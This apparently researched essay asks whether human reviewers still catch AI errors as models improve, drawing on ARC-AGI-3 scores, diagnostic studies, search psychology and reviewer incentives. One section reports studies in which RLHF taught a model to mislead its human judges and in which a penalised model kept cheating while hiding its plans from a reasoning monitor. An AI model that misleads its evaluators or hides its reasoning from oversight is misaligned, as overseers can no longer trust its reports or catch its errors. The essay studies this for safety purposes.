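Medicine has a large literature, so a disease that is rare in the clinic may be familiar to a model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test meant to be unfamiliar to both people and models. It consists of small games on a coloured grid. There are no instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable pictures. The designers checked that two games were different enough by asking whether a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate programs.

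In March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored below 1%. Here is what happened next.

| Model | Standard set-up | OpenAI's own set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figure for Sol comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and Faisal (2026) reports the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*.

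The human and model figures aren't directly comparable. "People can solve every game" does not mean that each person solves all of them, and a model's score also depends on how many moves it needs. But with OpenAI's set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

Much of the human advantage also depended on how the testers ran the model. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. OpenAI's set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, which raised its score by 37 points. A human reviewer hired in September to cover the weakness would have been compensating for a feature missing from the standard set-up.

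These results show that a large human lead on unfamiliar problems can vanish within months, but not that it will vanish everywhere. The ARC Prize Foundation points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A type of problem can also become familiar to models once a test becomes popular. On an earlier version of the test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number code for the colours in its reasoning without being given it. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model had trained on such puzzles.

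### A rare disease that models still missed

Other evidence shows that models have a clear weakness on rare cases. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease. The models first suggested three diagnoses from the patient's history, then gave a final one after seeing the test results.

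| Model | Common disease, final diagnosis right | Rare disease, first suggestion right | Rare disease, final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 82% | 7% | 29% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 93% | 11% | 25% |

Wang and colleagues found 61 faults in the models' wrong diagnoses of the rare disease. The most common fault (21 of 61) was neglecting negative evidence, such as a test result that counts against the suggested diagnosis. Favouring common diseases, the obvious explanation, accounted for only 9. The researchers therefore advise clinicians to check whether the model has taken negative evidence into account. A reviewer could do this without having seen the rare disease before.

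The models date from early 2025. The researchers tested no doctors, so we don't know how many of these errors a doctor would have corrected. One rare disease also can't represent all rare diseases, and this one is difficult partly because its symptoms are spread over several organs. But the differences between the models fit the argument that human review adds less as models learn unusual cases. All four models did about equally well on the common disease, but on the rare one, the two better models were more than 40 points ahead of the other two. A hospital that switched from a weaker model to a stronger one would have gained most on the cases where it might have relied on a doctor.

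### Are the remaining errors easier to spot?

Even if models make fewer errors, people might correct a larger share of them. A model that has learned the textbook material may still make mistakes that any attentive reader would notice.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, classified the errors of weaker and stronger models on the same 67 hard cases. All the patients had stomach or bowel symptoms, though many turned out to have diseases of other organs. Each model answered every case four times, for 268 answers per model. An answer was wrong if none of its diagnoses was correct or pointed in a useful direction. Five experienced gastroenterologists classified their own errors in the same way.

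| | Wrong answers | Lacked the knowledge | Ignored a key clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 207 of 268 | 40 | 116 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 186 of 268 | 60 | 102 |
| GPT-4o | 96 of 268 | 4 | 70 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 90 of 268 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 of 268 | 0 | 25 |
| Five doctors | 224 of 335 | 144 | 24 |

The stronger models had almost no gaps in their knowledge and ignored far fewer clues, but they did not misinterpret fewer. GPT-4o misinterpreted a key clue in 18 answers, and Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each did so in 35. By Claude 3.5 Sonnet, misinterpretation had become the most common kind of error.

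Reviewers may find it harder to catch a clue that the model explains wrongly than one it leaves out. A doctor can spot an omission by comparing the model's answer with the patient's notes, but has to know enough to reject a wrong explanation. The doctors' own errors came mostly from gaps in knowledge, so they may often have lacked the knowledge to do this.

The doctors did better on stomach and bowel diseases, their own specialty, than on other diseases, while the models did worse on them. The most accurate doctor put the right diagnosis first in 64% of the stomach and bowel cases, compared with 45% for Sonnet. That gap could be due to chance, and this doctor was the best of 22. Still, a specialist seems more likely than a generalist to correct a strong model's errors.

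Sonnet invented details in 21% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 63%, usually to support a diagnosis. But for nearly every model, answers with invented details were about as likely to be right as answers without them. So a reviewer who catches a fabricated symptom has found a real fault, but hasn't learned much about whether the diagnosis is wrong.

Yang and colleagues did not count how often doctors were right on the cases a model missed, and all of these models are now old. More recently, HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models name the final diagnosis accurately but are worse at listing the possibilities beforehand. The models in the rare-disease study had the same difficulty. A doctor might therefore add more at the start of a case, when choosing which tests to order, than by checking the final diagnosis.

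Outside medicine, *Humanity's First Exam* shows that leading models make some errors that people easily avoid, mostly in reading pictures. But the studies of fallacies and grid puzzles suggested that stronger models' wrong answers look more like people's. Models' errors may be growing less like people's in reading images but more like them in reasoning. If so, reviewers should stay useful longer for checking images than for checking arguments.

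### Errors that survive human approval

Developers often train models to give answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters can reward only what looks right to them.

For example, suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 70. Training on their ratings removes 63 of those 70 and none of the other 30. The model now makes 37 errors, but reviewers would notice only 7 of them, or 19%. If training against a reliable answer key had instead removed 63 errors regardless of whether reviewers would notice them, reviewers would still notice about 70% of the remaining errors.

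Training on human labels has a similar limit. A model that exactly reproduced the majority vote of a group of raters would be wrong wherever the group was wrong, so the group could correct none of the model's errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback, with three to ten minutes for each answer. The training made the model more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. With more time or better tools, people might have caught more of the errors.

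Later work found the same thing when a model did the checking. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalized a model whenever a monitor flagged plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. It seems risky to train a model on the same signal later used to catch its errors, whether a person or a model does the checking.

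How far this applies depends on the task. In mathematics and much of programming, developers can check answers automatically, so training can remove errors that no person would notice. There is no such check for whether an AI agent's report is misleading or which of two replies is more helpful, so human approval may be the main training signal. To add value on that kind of work, reviewers would need something the people who rated the training answers didn't have, such as expertise or the chance to see the outcome.

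The Dutch word puzzles give a rough idea of how the overlap changes as models improve. The error correlation (φ) between a person and the model was 0.19 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was almost the same for the weakest and strongest models. As in the earlier example with error rates of 20% and 2%, the share of the model's errors that people could correct fell while φ stayed about the same. This would happen if training left the errors people miss, but also if some puzzles were just very hard for everyone. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers three models from two developers.

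### Rare errors are harder to catch

Even if a better model makes the same kinds of errors but less often, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of them.

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. People who rarely find anything give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report that they have found something.

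If reviewers of AI answers missed errors at the same rates, they would catch 840 of the 1,000 errors from a model that was wrong on 10% of 10,000 answers, and 70 of the 100 errors from a model that was wrong on 1%. They would read about 12 answers for each error they caught with the first model and about 143 with the second. Most of that increase comes from errors being rarer, since even reviewers who still missed only 16% would have to read about 119. The exact miss rates may not carry over, because reading an argument is not much like searching a picture.

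As a model improves, it is partly sensible to ask for stronger evidence before acting on a reviewer's flag. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the model errs on 20% of cases, 80% of the flags are correct. If it errs on 2%, only about 25% are, although the reviewer is just as skilled. At that lower error rate, acting on a flag is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

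Reviewers also have less reason to make an effort as models improve. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the operations researcher Gérard Cachon argues that workers who expect to find no errors will stop checking carefully. He says the price of motivating them "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

As a model improves, it can become more expensive to motivate reviewers to check its work. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at 75 cents, and corrects 80% of errors without making any right answers wrong. The employer can't see whether the reviewer has checked, so it pays a bonus whenever the final answer is right. If the model errs on 20% of cases, checking raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 96%, and the bonus must be at least $4.69 to make checking worthwhile. If the model errs on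 2%, checking raises the chance only from 98% to 99.6%, and the bonus must be at least $46.88. The employer would pay this on almost every case, including those where the reviewer did nothing.

A bonus for each error caught would be cheaper. The bonus would also have to rise to $46.88, but the employer would pay it so rarely that the average cost would stay at 75 cents per case. The employer would need someone who can confirm that each reported error is real.

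Planting cases with known errors helps with both problems. If one case in twenty contains a planted error, paying reviewers $18.75 for each one they catch is enough to make checking worthwhile, however good the model becomes. Planting errors also makes them less rare. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became scarce again. However, the planted errors would have to look like the model's own, or reviewers would learn to recognize only the planted ones.

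The experiment with nonsense words suggested that people forget exceptions they no longer encounter, so practice matters most for atypical cases. A reviewer whose model now handles most unusual cases correctly may approve them without thinking and lose the experience that made the review useful. Prasanna Tambe, who hosted the Wharton discussion, suggested occasionally taking the AI away to keep people's skills sharp.

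### How to find out

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to change only the model, with the same people judging the same cases, and measure the opportunity separately for typical and atypical cases.

The reviewers would first answer every case without help. Researchers could keep these answers and compare them with each new model's answers. As in the tests proposed earlier for the theories of categorization, other people would rate how typical each case is, and the answer key would not depend on a vote. A measure of how unusual each case is for the model would also be useful. The cases would have to stay private so that later models couldn't train on them.

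If models are simply learning the unusual cases, human review should have less room to add value on atypical cases because the models make fewer errors there, but people should still correct about the same share of those errors. If the remaining errors are easier to spot, people should correct a larger share. If training leaves the errors that people miss, they should correct a smaller share, with the largest drop on tasks where human approval was the main training signal.

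A second part of the study would show reviewers the models' answers. Reviewers can't judge a case afresh once they have seen it, so each would get a random mix of unfamiliar cases, some with answers from older models and some with answers from newer ones. To measure the low-prevalence effect as well, the researchers could keep the errors the same and vary the number of correct answers mixed in with them.

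Testing this would take a large study. Researchers need about 100 model errors to estimate, within ten percentage points either way, the share that people correct. If a model errs on 2% of atypical cases and 0.5% of typical ones, finding 100 errors in each group takes 5,000 atypical cases and 20,000 typical ones. Researchers could avoid most of the work by giving reviewers every case that at least one model got wrong and only a sample of the rest, but they would have to go back to the same reviewers whenever a new model made a new error.

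Microsoft is planning a hospital study in Boston that could supply part of this. According to EconoTimes, patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. That would be enough to complete the four-cell table for real patients. If the researchers also recorded how typical each patient was and kept the full case records, they could test later models on the same cases and see which of the physicians' corrections were still needed.
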